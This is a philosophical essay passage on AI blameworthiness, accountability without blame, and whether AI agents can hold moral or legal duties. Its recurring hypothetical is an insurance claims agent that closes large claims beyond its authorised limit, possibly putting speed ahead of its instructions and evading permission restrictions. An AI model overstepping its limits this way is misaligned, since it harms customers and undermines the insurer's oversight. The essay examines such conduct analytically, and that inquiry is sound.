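Altehenger and colleagues also have to show that a missing desire can explain what Tesber did. Crops may fail because the rains did not come, but nobody would say they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to Earth. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people. A dog or a toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so Altehenger and colleagues avoid blaming dogs and toddlers.

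It is strange to count Tesber as blameworthy, and the dog not, partly because somebody else could have built Tesber differently. That sounds more like a complaint about the designers, whom the argument also allows us to blame. Altehenger and colleagues also reply that it would not matter much if dogs were blameworthy in so mild a sense. This second reply is probably better, but it also shows that accepting the conclusion commits us to very little.

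Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that even a robot with the relevant control and knowledge would not be fit to be held responsible, because engineers gave it its goals and values, so it resembles a manipulated person. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis would still be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so. This answer works for attributability, which is all they claim. Like Watson's point about upbringing, it leaves open whether anyone may fairly punish Travis or Tesber.

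*Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, by contrast, classifies an agent that breaks a norm as blameworthy, at least at first sight, if the agent was committed to that norm. An agent that keeps the norm without being committed to it merely conforms. Tesber was never committed to sparing pedestrians, so on this view its indifference is a reason not to blame it. Altehenger and colleagues treat that indifference as the reason to blame it. Most people would blame Travis for the same indifference, so anyone who wants to exempt Tesber must find something that Travis has and Tesber lacks, such as the ability to take on a commitment.

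According to Altehenger and colleagues, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King argued in 2023 that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses to some decision-making algorithms. If so, some algorithms are blameworthy in the sense that the accountability proposal rules out.

### Useful blame and deserved blame

Blaming a machine might be worthwhile even if the machine does not deserve it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) examine what blame does for people and ask which of these functions it can still serve when the target is an AI system. Retribution is not one of them, because blame probably cannot hurt such a system, and in any case they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer. Blame could change a system's behaviour if engineers built it to learn from blame. It might even work better than on people, who can accept criticism but fail to act on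 it out of weakness of will.

Blame has several other functions that do not need any response from the system. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, pedestrians can protest that their safety matters, show others which norms they care about, and start a discussion about how cars should behave. Altehenger and Menges compare this to condemning American slaveholders, who are dead and cannot answer. But the slaveholders deserved blame, so the comparison shows only that blame can be useful when its target cannot respond, which is less than their argument needs.

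Altehenger and Menges also think blame helps people to manage relationships. They imagine that an AI system replaces Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. The system is supposed to prioritise the staff plan, but it starts to prioritise searching the internet for bargains, and the plans become faulty. The household stops relying on it and orders a new one. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, changing one's attitudes in this way counts as blame. But people treat an unreliable dishwasher the same way, and the household can withdraw the system from use without thinking that it deserved anything.

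Altehenger and Menges claim only that the benefits of blaming an AI system are a reason to do it, which other considerations may outweigh. In the article on Tesber, Altehenger and colleagues explain that if the system did not deserve the blame, blaming it would be unfitting, whatever the benefits. Amusement at a boss's unfunny joke is likewise unfitting, even if laughing helps one's career.

A worse fault of undeserved blame is that it usually hurts someone who does not deserve it. Altehenger and Menges think this objection does not apply when blame cannot harm its target. They accept that blaming a machine may distract attention from a guilty designer or company, and that this is sometimes reason enough not to do it. Véliz gives this danger more weight. She thinks that treating algorithms as moral agents gains people nothing and may let those who build and use them escape blame.

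Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems cannot be blameworthy and asks what anyone would lose as a result. Theorists credit blame with many benefits, which Gogoshin reduces to two main ones. Blame encourages responsible behaviour and so prevents harm, and it gets wrongdoers to apologise and repair what they have done. It often fails at both. People may learn to avoid blame rather than to avoid doing harm, and many offenders are too poor or disadvantaged to make the repairs others demand of them.

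Gogoshin borrows an example of an alternative from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers hid their mistakes, and cars left the factory with several defects. The company later began to treat reports of small problems as valuable and looked for their causes in the whole process. Its cars became known for their quality. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

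The workers in Waller's examples hid their mistakes because they were afraid of losing their jobs, so the examples bear more directly on the engineers and supervisors around an AI system than on the system itself. But they do support part of the accountability proposal. The reformed Toyota dropped only the blame, even though its workers were people who could have deserved it. The company still had standards, workers still reported what had gone wrong, and the company still made changes afterwards.

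Gogoshin suggests that the people with a legitimate stake in an AI system should take control before anyone deploys it, and does not recommend that machines answer for what they do. These stakeholders should know how often the system fails and agree that its role is necessary and in the public interest.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, is more willing to extend responsibility to machines. He describes a view on which responsibility is a process and holding someone responsible comes before being responsible. This departs from most of the debate. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) notes that those who accept artificial moral agents and those who reject them both assume that the question is which properties a system has. If holding comes first, the question is what people can do by holding machines responsible. Altehenger and Menges cite Tigard for the idea that a system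 could use reinforcement learning to change its behaviour in response to blame. Elsewhere they cite him, with Schulte, for the view that a machine can fail to care only in a metaphorical sense. So people could hold a machine responsible by giving it feedback, but they could not rightly accuse it of ill will.

This approach risks erasing the difference between useful and deserved blame. If being responsible is just a result of how people treat someone, they could make anything responsible by treating it that way. But the practice of blaming has its own rules about who is excused. People withdraw their blame when they learn that a seizure caused a slap, even if blaming the person would have made them feel better. Anyone who extends the practice to machines would have to decide whether those rules exempt them, which again raises the question of whether machines meet the conditions of control,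 understanding and will.

### What the answer would mean for the proposal

If AI systems are not blameworthy in any sense, the proposal is right to leave out blame, but whether it can work depends on why they are not blameworthy. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that they are not because somebody else gave them their goals. That would not stop a system from explaining its conduct to a forum. Véliz argues that algorithms cannot respond to reasons at all. If she is right, it would make no sense to ask the claims agent to justify the twelve closures. People could still inspect and correct it, but this would look much like Strawson's objective attitude.

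Altehenger and colleagues' verdict would preserve more of the proposal. A forum could judge that the agent had been careless about the limits of its authority without resenting it or wanting to punish it. The judgement would also help the insurer choose a remedy. If the closures resulted from missing currency information, repairing the data would be enough. If the agent made them because it puts speed ahead of its instructions, taking away its permission to close large claims would not change that priority, and the agent might go on to break other rules. The insurer would have to modify the system itself. Accepting this verdict would mean narrowing "without blameworthiness" to something like "without resentment or punishment". Smith would reject even this compromise, because she thinks there is only one kind of moral responsibility.

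For now, uncertainty seems more reasonable than either verdict. The insurer can still restrict the agent to protect its customers without deciding what the agent deserves, but the uncertainty matters more for harsher treatment. Altehenger and Menges consider blame harmless to AI systems mainly because these systems probably have no painful experiences. Véliz, however, thinks that only a being with feelings can deserve blame, and that every moral agent is also a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake. If she is right, any evidence that an AI system could deserve blame would also be evidence that blame could hurt it.

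## Whether accountability survives without blame

When a thermostat lets a hospital ward get too cold, an engineer recalibrates it, but nobody would say that the engineer has held the thermostat to account. A critic of the proposal can say the same about AI systems. If the insurer retrains the claims agent or takes away its permission to close large claims, the insurer has maintained a piece of equipment, and calling this "accountability" only gives it a grander name. A defender might answer that the agent, unlike a thermostat, had the rule about 5,000 euros in front of it, can say something about why it closed the claims, and can take in an explanation of why it should have passed them on. But people blame each other partly because they have these abilities. The defender therefore faces a dilemma, because the more an AI system resembles a person, the more sense it makes to speak of its accountability,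 but the harder it becomes to leave blame out.

### The objective attitude

The objection that all this is maintenance relies heavily on the idea of the objective attitude. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) starts from how much people care about each other's intentions. If someone steps on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will not resent him in the same way. Resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, and it rests on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of goodwill.

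An excuse leaves the demand for goodwill in force, since a man who lost his balance may have had all the goodwill anyone could ask of him. An exemption, such as severe delusion, suspends the demand. The objective attitude that replaces it can include pity, fear and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson says you can talk and even negotiate with someone you regard this way, but you can at most pretend to reason with him. This is awkward for the proposal to hold AI accountable without blame, because a forum that only pretends to reason with an agent is not really asking it for an account.

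Strawson also ties moral demands for goodwill to blame. He writes that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes" as indignation and disapproval. If the same were true of all demands, the proposal would fail, because nobody could demand anything of the claims agent without being ready to feel indignant when it fell short. But a tax office demands that returns arrive by a certain date, and an official can fine someone for a late one without feeling indignant. The 5,000-euro limit is a rule of this sort. The proposal is compatible with Strawson's point if it is limited to institutional accountability, which is all that Bovens's definition requires, though some of the proposal's defenders may have hoped for something more moral.

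In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) argues that the objective attitude is appropriate towards existing AI systems in all three of Shoemaker's senses of responsibility. He rules out attributability because he thinks AI systems care about nothing and that any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them.

Tollon rules out answerability because these systems make no judgements. A doctor may rely on a diagnostic system's advice, but Tollon denies that this advice is a judgement, because the system can offer only technical explanations of how it reached its result. He thinks that only people can justify the result, which means showing that it was acceptable by standards outside the system.

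Tollon says that existing AI systems are not accountable in Shoemaker's sense because they cannot weigh anyone's interests, so it is not fitting to be angry at them for poor regard for others. It is natural to be furious with a phone that fails, but absurd to take revenge on it. He compares AI systems with psychopaths, whom he exempts from accountability because they cannot appreciate why what they did was wrong. People still think badly of a psychopath's character and expect him to give reasons, but Tollon exempts AI systems from those responses too.

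If Tollon is right on every point, only maintenance remains. But the points do not matter equally to the proposal. Its defenders gave up anger at the start, and a forum can hold an agent to account without judging its character. They do need the agent to be able to justify what it did. Tollon's argument is weakest on this point because it relies on what AI systems could do in 2022, and his examples are diagnostic tools and a streaming service. A language-model agent can appeal to outside standards, at least in words. It might cite a policy's exclusion of flood damage as its reason for refusing a claim.

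Such words may be hollow, and Tollon sees a similar danger in what Tigard calls "technological answerability", a system's ability to recognise people's demands for answers and respond to them. For example, a streaming service could tell a viewer that it suggested a programme because of her viewing history or a sponsorship deal. Tollon accepts that such answers might satisfy people, but warns that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in the system's design.

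### People who answer without being at fault

Human institutions hold people to account in several situations where nobody thinks they did anything blameworthy. In 1974 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of Smedleys, a British canning company, over a tin of peas that contained a caterpillar, although the magistrates had found that the company took all reasonable care. This was strict liability, under which a court can convict people or make them pay without asking about their state of mind. The criminal court held Smedleys accountable for its causal role in the sale of the tin and did not require fault.

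Strict liability keeps the standard and the consequences, but the account hardly matters, since a good explanation may make no difference. Strict liability also works mainly through fines and compensation, which require a person or thing with assets. Claimants in admiralty courts can sue a ship in its own name, and the ship is worth money at auction, but the claims agent owns nothing.

Under Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability, a person can owe an account of a harm without automatically incurring a penalty. *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) develops the idea from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child in an accident that he could not have prevented. For Kiener, a person is morally answerable for a harm if he caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Drivers must guard against hitting pedestrians, so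 the driver owes the child's family an answer. He might briefly say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, and acknowledge his part in it. The family may ask him even if they already know that he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still holds after someone fails to act on it. Parents who fail to take their children to the beach today have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver cannot undo the death, but answering for it is part of the next best thing he can do. Shoemaker, by contrast, thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement that the driver endorses or has grounds to revise.

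Kiener's argument for his two conditions assumes a moral and rational agent. By answering, the driver assures the family that he respects them and shares their values. If he refused to answer and shrugged off the death as bad luck, people could still blame him for that. They could not blame the claims agent for refusing, even though it might seem to meet both conditions, since it caused the twelve closures and, if it can have duties, had a duty to refer those claims. Kiener applies his idea to the people who develop and use AI, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) likewise places strict answerability on the person who gives an agent its task and its limits.

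Medical regulators sometimes act before a doctor has harmed anyone. A surgeon who develops a tremor has done nothing wrong, but she is accountable to her regulator, which can restrict or suspend her practice to protect patients if the tremor impairs her fitness to practise. British law has traditionally not let a tribunal strike a doctor off on grounds of health alone, which suggests that the absence of fault can limit the severity of the outcome.

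The surgeon's case is a good precedent for withdrawing an AI system because it has become unsafe. It is less clearly a precedent for holding the system to account, because an inspector can also take an unsafe lift out of service without holding the lift to account. Unlike the lift, though, the surgeon can take part in the process by disputing the medical findings, or by offering to give up operating and continue to teach.

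Blame-free incident reviews probably come closest to what the insurer would do after the twelve closures. The international rules on air accident investigation make prevention the sole objective, not apportioning blame or liability. Hospitals and software companies hold similar reviews. After a website goes down, the engineer who typed the wrong command tells her colleagues what she saw and why the command looked right, and they look for ways to prevent the same mistake. She answers to her team because she helped cause the outage, rather than because she was at fault. The protection from blame usually covers only honest mistakes, so an engineer who had sabotaged the website would face a different process.

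Such a review often leads to changes in procedures and equipment, while the engineer goes back to work. Kun, who thinks accountability requires a sanction, might say that the review only gathers information. This objection only partly applies to an AI agent, because the agent is both the actor and a piece of the equipment. When the insurer rewrites the agent's instructions, it changes both the procedure and the actor.

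But the critic can then repeat the charge that this is only maintenance. Air accident investigators get information from both the pilot and the flight recorder, but only the pilot gives an account. The critic will say that the claims agent, although it can talk, only supplies information, as the recorder does.

Young children do not belong entirely on either side of that contrast. A child answers to its parents, but as Tollon points out, the reason for punishing it is its moral development rather than desert. Strawson holds that parents cannot take a purely objective attitude or purely its opposite. They constantly shift between the two, and the child's rehearsal of responsibility gradually becomes real responsibility. This precedent does not transfer directly to the claims agent, because the insurer is not raising it to be a responsible adult, but it shows that people can treat the same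 being partly as something to train and partly as someone to reason with.

### Giving up desert

In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, Pereboom and Caruso deny that anyone is ever blameworthy in the sense of "basic desert". In this sense, a person who knowingly does wrong deserves blame just for having done it, whatever good or harm the blame would do. They argue that what people do ultimately results from factors beyond their control, and that this would be true even if some events happened by chance.

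Philosophers who reject desert would still call wrongdoers to account. They think it is legitimate to ask someone why he did what he did and whether he thinks it was right. If his reasons are poor, other people may invite him to consider what his action shows about his character, demand an apology or ask him to reform. He answers to the people he has harmed or threatened. The aim is to protect those people, reconcile them with him and improve him morally, rather than to give him what he deserves. Pereboom and Caruso defend detaining dangerous offenders by comparing it to quarantining sick people, who have done nothing to deserve it.

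This is the only precedent in which nobody is ever blameworthy, at least in the sense of basic desert. It is also the most controversial, because it depends on scepticism about free will. Engineers shaped the claims agent, but if the sceptics are right, this makes it less different from humans than people tend to think, because humans are also shaped by factors beyond their control. The aim of protection applies easily to the agent, and something like moral improvement might apply too, but it is hard to see what reconciliation with it would involve.

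It is unclear whether Pereboom leaves out blame or only desert. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a commentary on one of his books, describes these questions and requests as a forward-looking form of blame. But if blame centres on resentment and indignation, he does mean to leave it out. He proposes replacing moral anger with a "stance of moral protest", modelled on Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King. The protester opposes the wrongdoer, perhaps fiercely, but typically aims to change how the wrongdoer is disposed to act.

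Pamela Hieronymi criticises this proposal in her review of Pereboom's 2021 book, *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She describes a chauvinist who thinks that promoting women at the same rate as men means lowering standards. She doubts that he could see things differently, but she resents his disrespect anyway, much as one can distrust a person who is unable to become more reliable. Her resentment is a reaction to him as another adult, not a means to any goal, and she considers it less invasive than trying to train or treat him.

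Her objection makes Pereboom's protest look rather like the objective attitude, with its talk of management and training. That may be a serious fault in how we treat other adults, who can expect us to treat them as equals, but it is much less obviously a fault in how an insurer treats a program. Hieronymi's example also creates a different difficulty for the proposal, because if people may resent what someone could not help, a machine's lack of free will would not be enough to exempt it. We would have to ask whether the machine has an outlook on other people that could be disrespectful.

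Philosophers still disagree about whether holding someone responsible requires desert and whether it essentially looks to the past. *It's (almost) all about desert* traces both disputes to Strawson's essay. Philosophers also disagree about Strawson's own position. He insisted that an account of responsibility based on social utility alone leaves out something vital, yet McGeer (2014) reads his position as avowedly consequentialist. So the proposal's interest in better future conduct does not by itself show that it has replaced responsibility with maintenance.

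### Whether the precedents carry over

Unless the sceptics about free will are right, nearly all the precedents of accountability without blame involve beings who are blameworthy on other occasions or will be one day. The lorry driver, the surgeon and the engineer could all have been negligent, and the child will grow up. The analogy may therefore not hold for AI systems, which are perhaps never blameworthy.

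Some parts of these practices seem to depend on blame being possible. The driver's assurance that he took care means something to the family because he might have been careless. The software team could blame the engineer but chooses not to, and the engineer probably speaks more freely as a result. The insurer isn't showing restraint when it doesn't blame a program, because nobody could sensibly blame one.

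Other parts of accountability do not depend on blameworthiness. Suppose that an airline pilot could explain her decisions and learn from an inquiry as well as any other pilot, but that it was never fitting to resent her. The investigators would still have what they need, because they rely on her only to understand the procedures, to say why she departed from them, and to fly differently once she sees what went wrong. The analogy with AI fails completely only if no being can have these abilities without also being blameworthy.

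Shoemaker's view of psychopaths suggests that at least part of accountability can survive without resentment. On that view, it makes sense to expect reasons from a psychopath but not to resent him, and this is a lasting fact about him, unlike the lorry driver's excuse. The precedent is uncomfortable, though, because people still disdain the psychopath's character, which is close to the mild sort of blame that Altehenger and colleagues would extend to machines.

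### Changing because of reasons

People maintaining a system can use any means that makes it behave better. Holding an agent to account differs from maintaining it if the agent can grasp the standard, give reasons for what it did, and change because of the reasons it hears. These abilities come in degrees, so there is probably no sharp line between a machine that people can only maintain and one that they can also hold to account.

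Baum and colleagues use a test from earlier work on human control of automated systems. A system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change what the system does. On its own, this test may be too easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it turns on the heating when the ward is cold and would not do so if the ward were warm. But nobody can tell it why patients need warmth. An engineer who turns the dial changes its setting without giving it a reason, so a thermostat belongs at the bottom of the scale.

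A spam filter that learns from its users ranks slightly higher, because when they mark a message as wrongly blocked, it becomes less likely to block similar ones. But a user cannot explain to it that the message mattered because it was a job offer. If someone mislabelled messages out of spite, the filter would learn from those labels just as readily as from honest ones.

A language-model agent can understand the explanation. Suppose the insurer tells the claims agent that humans must check large claims because a customer who is wrongly denied a large payment may be unable to repair her home. A customer then submits two claims of 3,000 euros each for damage from the same burst pipe. Neither exceeds the limit, so an agent that only follows the rule will decide both itself. An agent that understands the reason for the rule will notice that the customer could lose 6,000 euros in total and refer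 both claims to a human.

The insurer could check this by changing the reason. If the limit existed only because the payment software fails on single sums above 5,000 euros, two payments of 3,000 would cause no trouble, and the agent could go ahead. The insurer could also give a bad reason, such as telling the agent to refer every customer whose surname begins with M because such customers bring bad luck. If the agent accepted this as readily as the explanation about home repairs, the quality of the reasons would have very little effect on it. The greater that effect, the less the insurer is merely pretending to reason with the agent.

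Good results from explaining a rule to an AI agent might not last. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether she sees why something matters and correct her understanding in conversation, but Baum and colleagues warn that talking to an AI agent may not change its underlying dispositions. The claims agent might handle the burst pipe well while the explanation is in the text it is processing, then return to the letter of the rule in its next session. To prevent this, someone would have to add the explanation to its standing instructions or retrain it. This is an unusual kind of maintenance, because an explanation in the instructions helps only if the agent can apply it to cases that the instructions do not mention.

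An agent can also respond well to some reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to a single action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may slow down, merge and give way perfectly but still fail to serve the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The claims agent might likewise understand the limit on large claims but reject small claims on technicalities because it misses the purpose of insurance.

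People do not meet the standard perfectly either. Pereboom and Caruso cite psychological research in which the causes of people's actions often differed from the reasons they gave. It would be unfair to demand complete self-knowledge from a machine before calling it accountable. Current language-model agents belong well above the spam filter. How far above may vary between agents and depends on how they do in tests like the one with the burst pipe.

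An agent that responded very well to reasons would be harder to exempt from blame, since some philosophers think this responsiveness is the kind of control that blame requires. But an agent could understand the limits of its authority without being able to care about the people those limits protect. Holding it accountable could then be more than maintenance without amounting to blame. This distinction would be harder to draw if the agent also came to give weight to the customer's need for a home she can live in. If it then closed her claim to save time, it would be hard to explain why she should not resent it.

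## Whether an AI system can have duties of its own

An agent can be accountable only if some standard binds it, so the claims agent would need at least one duty of its own. The wording of a rule such as "The agent must refer every claim above 5,000 euros" does not establish that it has one, because people also use "must" about machines that plainly have no duties. For example, a building inspector who writes that a lift must stop level with the floor is instructing the engineers.

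### What "must" can mean

The sentence about the agent may mean only that the agent is built to refer large claims. It may mean that someone, presumably the insurer, must make the agent refer them. Or it may mean that the agent itself must refer them, and that the failure is its own if it doesn't.

It usually makes no difference which of these meanings people intend. But suppose the insurer tests the agent thoroughly, checks on it daily and limits its permissions, and the agent still finds a way to close a large claim. The insurer may have done everything anyone could ask. In that case, if anyone has broken a rule, it must be the agent. Otherwise, the only duty was the insurer's, and the closure was an accident.

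At least three things seem necessary for the agent itself to have the duty. Someone with the standing to do so must have addressed the rule to the agent. The agent must be able to recognise when the rule applies and act accordingly. And closing a large claim must count as the agent's own act, not just as something that went wrong at the insurer.

Smakman, in *Robots and Moral Obligation* (2016), argues against programming robots with concepts such as obligation, because people use these concepts partly to motivate each other. A completely rational robot needs no extra motivation and can manage with a concept of what promotes well-being. This argument does not fit very well with the agents that companies now build. The insurer gives a language-model agent its limit in words, and the agent sometimes exceeds it. A rule that the agent can read as a rule is therefore useful, although it might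 still not amount to a duty.

### The argument from obligation to blame

In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill gives a reason to doubt that an AI system could have duties of its own. He holds that people call an act wrong only if they mean that whoever did it ought to be punished, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. We would like people to do many things, and may even despise them for not doing them, without thinking that they are bound to do them. In those cases, Mill says, we do not blame them.

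Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, turns this into a claim about concepts. An act is morally wrong if and only if it would be blameworthy when done without an excuse. Applied to machines, the argument is short:

1. An agent is morally obliged to do something only if it would be blameworthy for failing to do it without an excuse.
2. AI systems cannot be blameworthy.
3. So AI systems have no moral obligations.

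This is a particular problem for anyone who wants accountability without blameworthiness, because they already accept the second premise. Altehenger and colleagues reject it, but by blame they mean only a judgement with some disapproval, whereas Darwall means attitudes like resentment and indignation. The premise might also stop being true one day. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats moral responsibility as requiring both free will and moral cognition, and allows that AI systems may eventually become candidates for it. But on Darwall's view such systems would acquire obligations and blameworthiness together, which would not help the case for accountability without blameworthiness.

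Darwall has a further condition that machines might meet more easily. Following Strawson and Watson, he thinks it makes sense to demand something of someone only if they can regulate their conduct by recognising that the demand is legitimate. An agent that changes how it handles claims after a good explanation, but not after a bad one, at least begins to do this. It could meet part of what Darwall requires for obligation even if it would be absurd to feel indignant towards it.

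*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) argues, without mentioning blame, that machines have no moral duties. It says that moral duties hold between parties who share authority over each other, and that AI cannot share this authority because it is not human. This argument is too quick, because it also implies that an intelligent and considerate Martian would have no duty not to kill us.

### Wrongdoing without blame

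The obvious way to attack Darwall's premise is to find wrongs for which nobody is to blame. Mason (2023), in *Morality and Blame*, defends a version of the premise but gives a promising example of such a wrong. Adam accidentally breaks his friend's precious vase, without negligence. He has an excuse, so he is not to blame, but Mason thinks what he did was still wrong, because an accident is not a justification.

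But Adam is normally open to blame. Mason contrasts him with Tom, a two-year-old who hits his mother when she takes away his toy, and Jenny, who strikes her partner while sleepwalking. Tom and Jenny are exempt from blame, and Mason thinks neither does anything morally wrong. On his account, demanding something of a person, unlike requesting it, conveys that they will be blameworthy if they fail to do it without a good excuse. An agent is subject to moral requirements only if someone can legitimately demand something of it in this sense, and nobody can legitimately demand anything of Tom. If AI systems are beyond blame, they resemble Tom more than Adam.

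Mason discusses three philosophers who explain wrongness without mentioning blame. One, Victor Tadros, holds that an act is wrong if the reasons against it are so weighty that it has no value as a free expression of agency. This account could apply to the claims agent's closures only if they express free agency. Another, Richard Rowland, connects moral requirements with reasons to favour making amends. The claims agent owns nothing it could use to make amends, and Mason objects that amends repair much less if they do not express guilt.

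Kieran Setiya's account of wrongdoing is easier for a machine to satisfy. He holds that an act is wrong if you should not do it and have no right to do it, so that others could stop you without infringing your rights. But if an AI system has no rights, everything it should not do would be wrong, presumably including minor errors such as misplacing a comma.

Animals offer another possible model. On a busy highway in Chile, a dog dragged an injured dog to safety. Delon (2024) writes in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that Mark Rowlands would count the rescuer as a "moral subject", a being that can act for moral reasons without being responsible for what it does. Delon doubts that this middle category is stable. If the requirements for acting for moral reasons are so undemanding that a dog can meet them, the requirements for responsibility may be undemanding too, and any stricter test for responsibility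 may also count against the claim that the dog had moral motives. Even if Rowlands is right, he has shown only that the dog did something good for a good reason, and nobody thinks it had a duty to attempt the rescue.

Wrongdoing can be separated from blame when an agent has an excuse, but this probably does not give AI systems moral duties. For that, the separation would also have to hold for agents who are always exempt from blame.

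### Legal duties

Darwall's premise is about moral obligation. He notes that etiquette, and law as legal positivists understand it, may bind people only by convention, so a rule could exist without giving anyone a genuine reason to follow it. Courts also convict without fault, as in the case of the caterpillar in the tin of peas.

Mason reads Hart as holding, very roughly, that a rule imposes a legal obligation when people think a breach of it merits sanctions, whether or not anyone actually deserves them. On this reading, an AI system could have a legal duty without ever deserving anything, provided officials treated its breaches as calling for an official response.

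However, sanctions might have little effect on such a system. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that AI agents cannot be meaningfully punished. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that designers can make a system respond to incentives and can just as easily switch that response off. This makes deterrence unreliable, but an official response could also be to retrain the system or take it out of use.

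The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that institutional duties frequently, and perhaps always, depend on moral ones, so robots that are not moral agents may be unable to have either. A human claims handler, for example, ought to follow the insurer's rules partly because she agreed to, but the AI claims agent made no such agreement. Criminal law binds people who never agreed to it, but Miller could answer that they have a moral duty to obey reasonable laws.

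The most detailed case for giving AI systems legal duties comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. For this purpose they propose a new legal category, the *legal actor*. An entity is a legal actor if the law does two things:

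1. It recognises the entity as capable of actions of its own, so that what the entity does is legally attributable to it.
2. It imposes duties on the entity.

A legal person has rights as well as duties, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the two can be separated. The law already protects many beings and things that have few or no duties, including young children, people in comas, corpses and rivers. O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical reason why duties could not likewise exist without rights. An entity qualifies for duties if it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour.

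In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues identify slavery as the "troublesome historical exception" to the rarity of duties without rights. Enslaved people had legal duties but no legal rights. They say that they mention slavery for completeness and that it should not be a model for anything. They presume that no such category has existed since abolition because people came to recognise that every natural being able to respond to legal reasoning, meaning every human, should have rights too.

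Slavery is a more damaging precedent than a footnote suggests. It shows that a legal system can impose duties without rights, but also that doing so can be monstrous. Enslaved people could follow legal reasoning, which is the ability that O'Keefe and colleagues think qualifies an AI system for duties. The best answer is that enslaved people had lives that mattered to them, while an AI system may have no interests to protect. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that possibility open. They also doubt that societies could indefinitely withhold rights from AI agents that had become economically and socially important.

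Someone might object that an AI agent is only a tool, and that we blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

But it would also be reasonable to require manufacturers to sell only knives that retract, and the example does not show why the knife needs a duty as well. The stronger reason to give the knife a duty is that it would have to distinguish murder from other uses. A blade that retracts on touching skin would be useless to a surgeon and to someone defending herself, so the knife would have to apply a legal standard to each case, and no manufacturer could work out every case in advance. The more judgement a rule requires, the more natural it is to address the rule to whoever makes the judgement.

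O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is based on the assumption that these people have legal duties of their own. A human agent need not obey an unlawful order, and obeying one does not excuse her from liability. If a company replaces her with an AI agent that has no duties, that assumption no longer holds.

### Knowledge and intention

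Many laws apply only to someone who acted knowingly or intentionally. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that some of these mental states may not require feelings. An intention, for instance, may consist largely of a plan or disposition to pursue some end. They also think courts can ask which way of attributing mental states to an AI system best protects society, regardless of what its mind is really like.

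One proposed rule is that an AI system "knows" whatever information it received while doing the task. Under this rule, the claims agent would have known that a claim was over the limit unless the software had left out the currency. The rule is crude, since the sum might appear only once in a 900-page file, but courts already treat companies as knowing what is in their own records.

Courts could also look at the agent's instructions, its training, its written reasoning and perhaps its internal workings. If the agent had written that closing a claim would break the rule but save time, that would be good evidence of intent. O'Keefe and colleagues are more cautious about inferring innocence from innocent-looking reasoning, because that reasoning may not reflect how the system reached its decision.

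One fallback proposal is to define offences for AI agents without requiring a mental state. For example, an AI agent that made a false statement to obtain property could count as committing the offence if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. An asterisk would mark the AI version to avoid confusion with the human crime, clearly separating breach from guilt.

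In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed these ideas in Cambridge. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a session on two approaches to mental states. Realists try to find out what is in the subject's mind, while interpretivists attribute whatever state best explains its behaviour. Participants were evenly split between the two approaches for humans, but most preferred some form of interpretivism for AI. Many remained sceptical about attributing mental states to AI systems at all.

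One proposal for how much care the law should expect of an AI system would treat the system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. This avoids the question of what the system was thinking. But if AI agents came to handle nearly all claims, the average would mostly describe them, and a mistake they all made equally often would, oddly, count as reasonable.

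### Actual and fictive duties

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that, under present law, saying that AI systems should follow the law is a bit like saying that cows should, because no law applies to cows. Unlike cows, AI agents can read laws and reason about them, but that alone does not make the laws apply to them.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares two approaches. Under the *actual* approach, the law imposes duties on AI agents, and "the agent broke the law" is true in the same way as it would be of a person. Under the *fictive* approach, the same statement means only that the agent did something that would have been illegal if a human had done it. Some legislators have already used the fictive approach. For example, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered certain conduct by AI models that would be a crime "if committed by a human".

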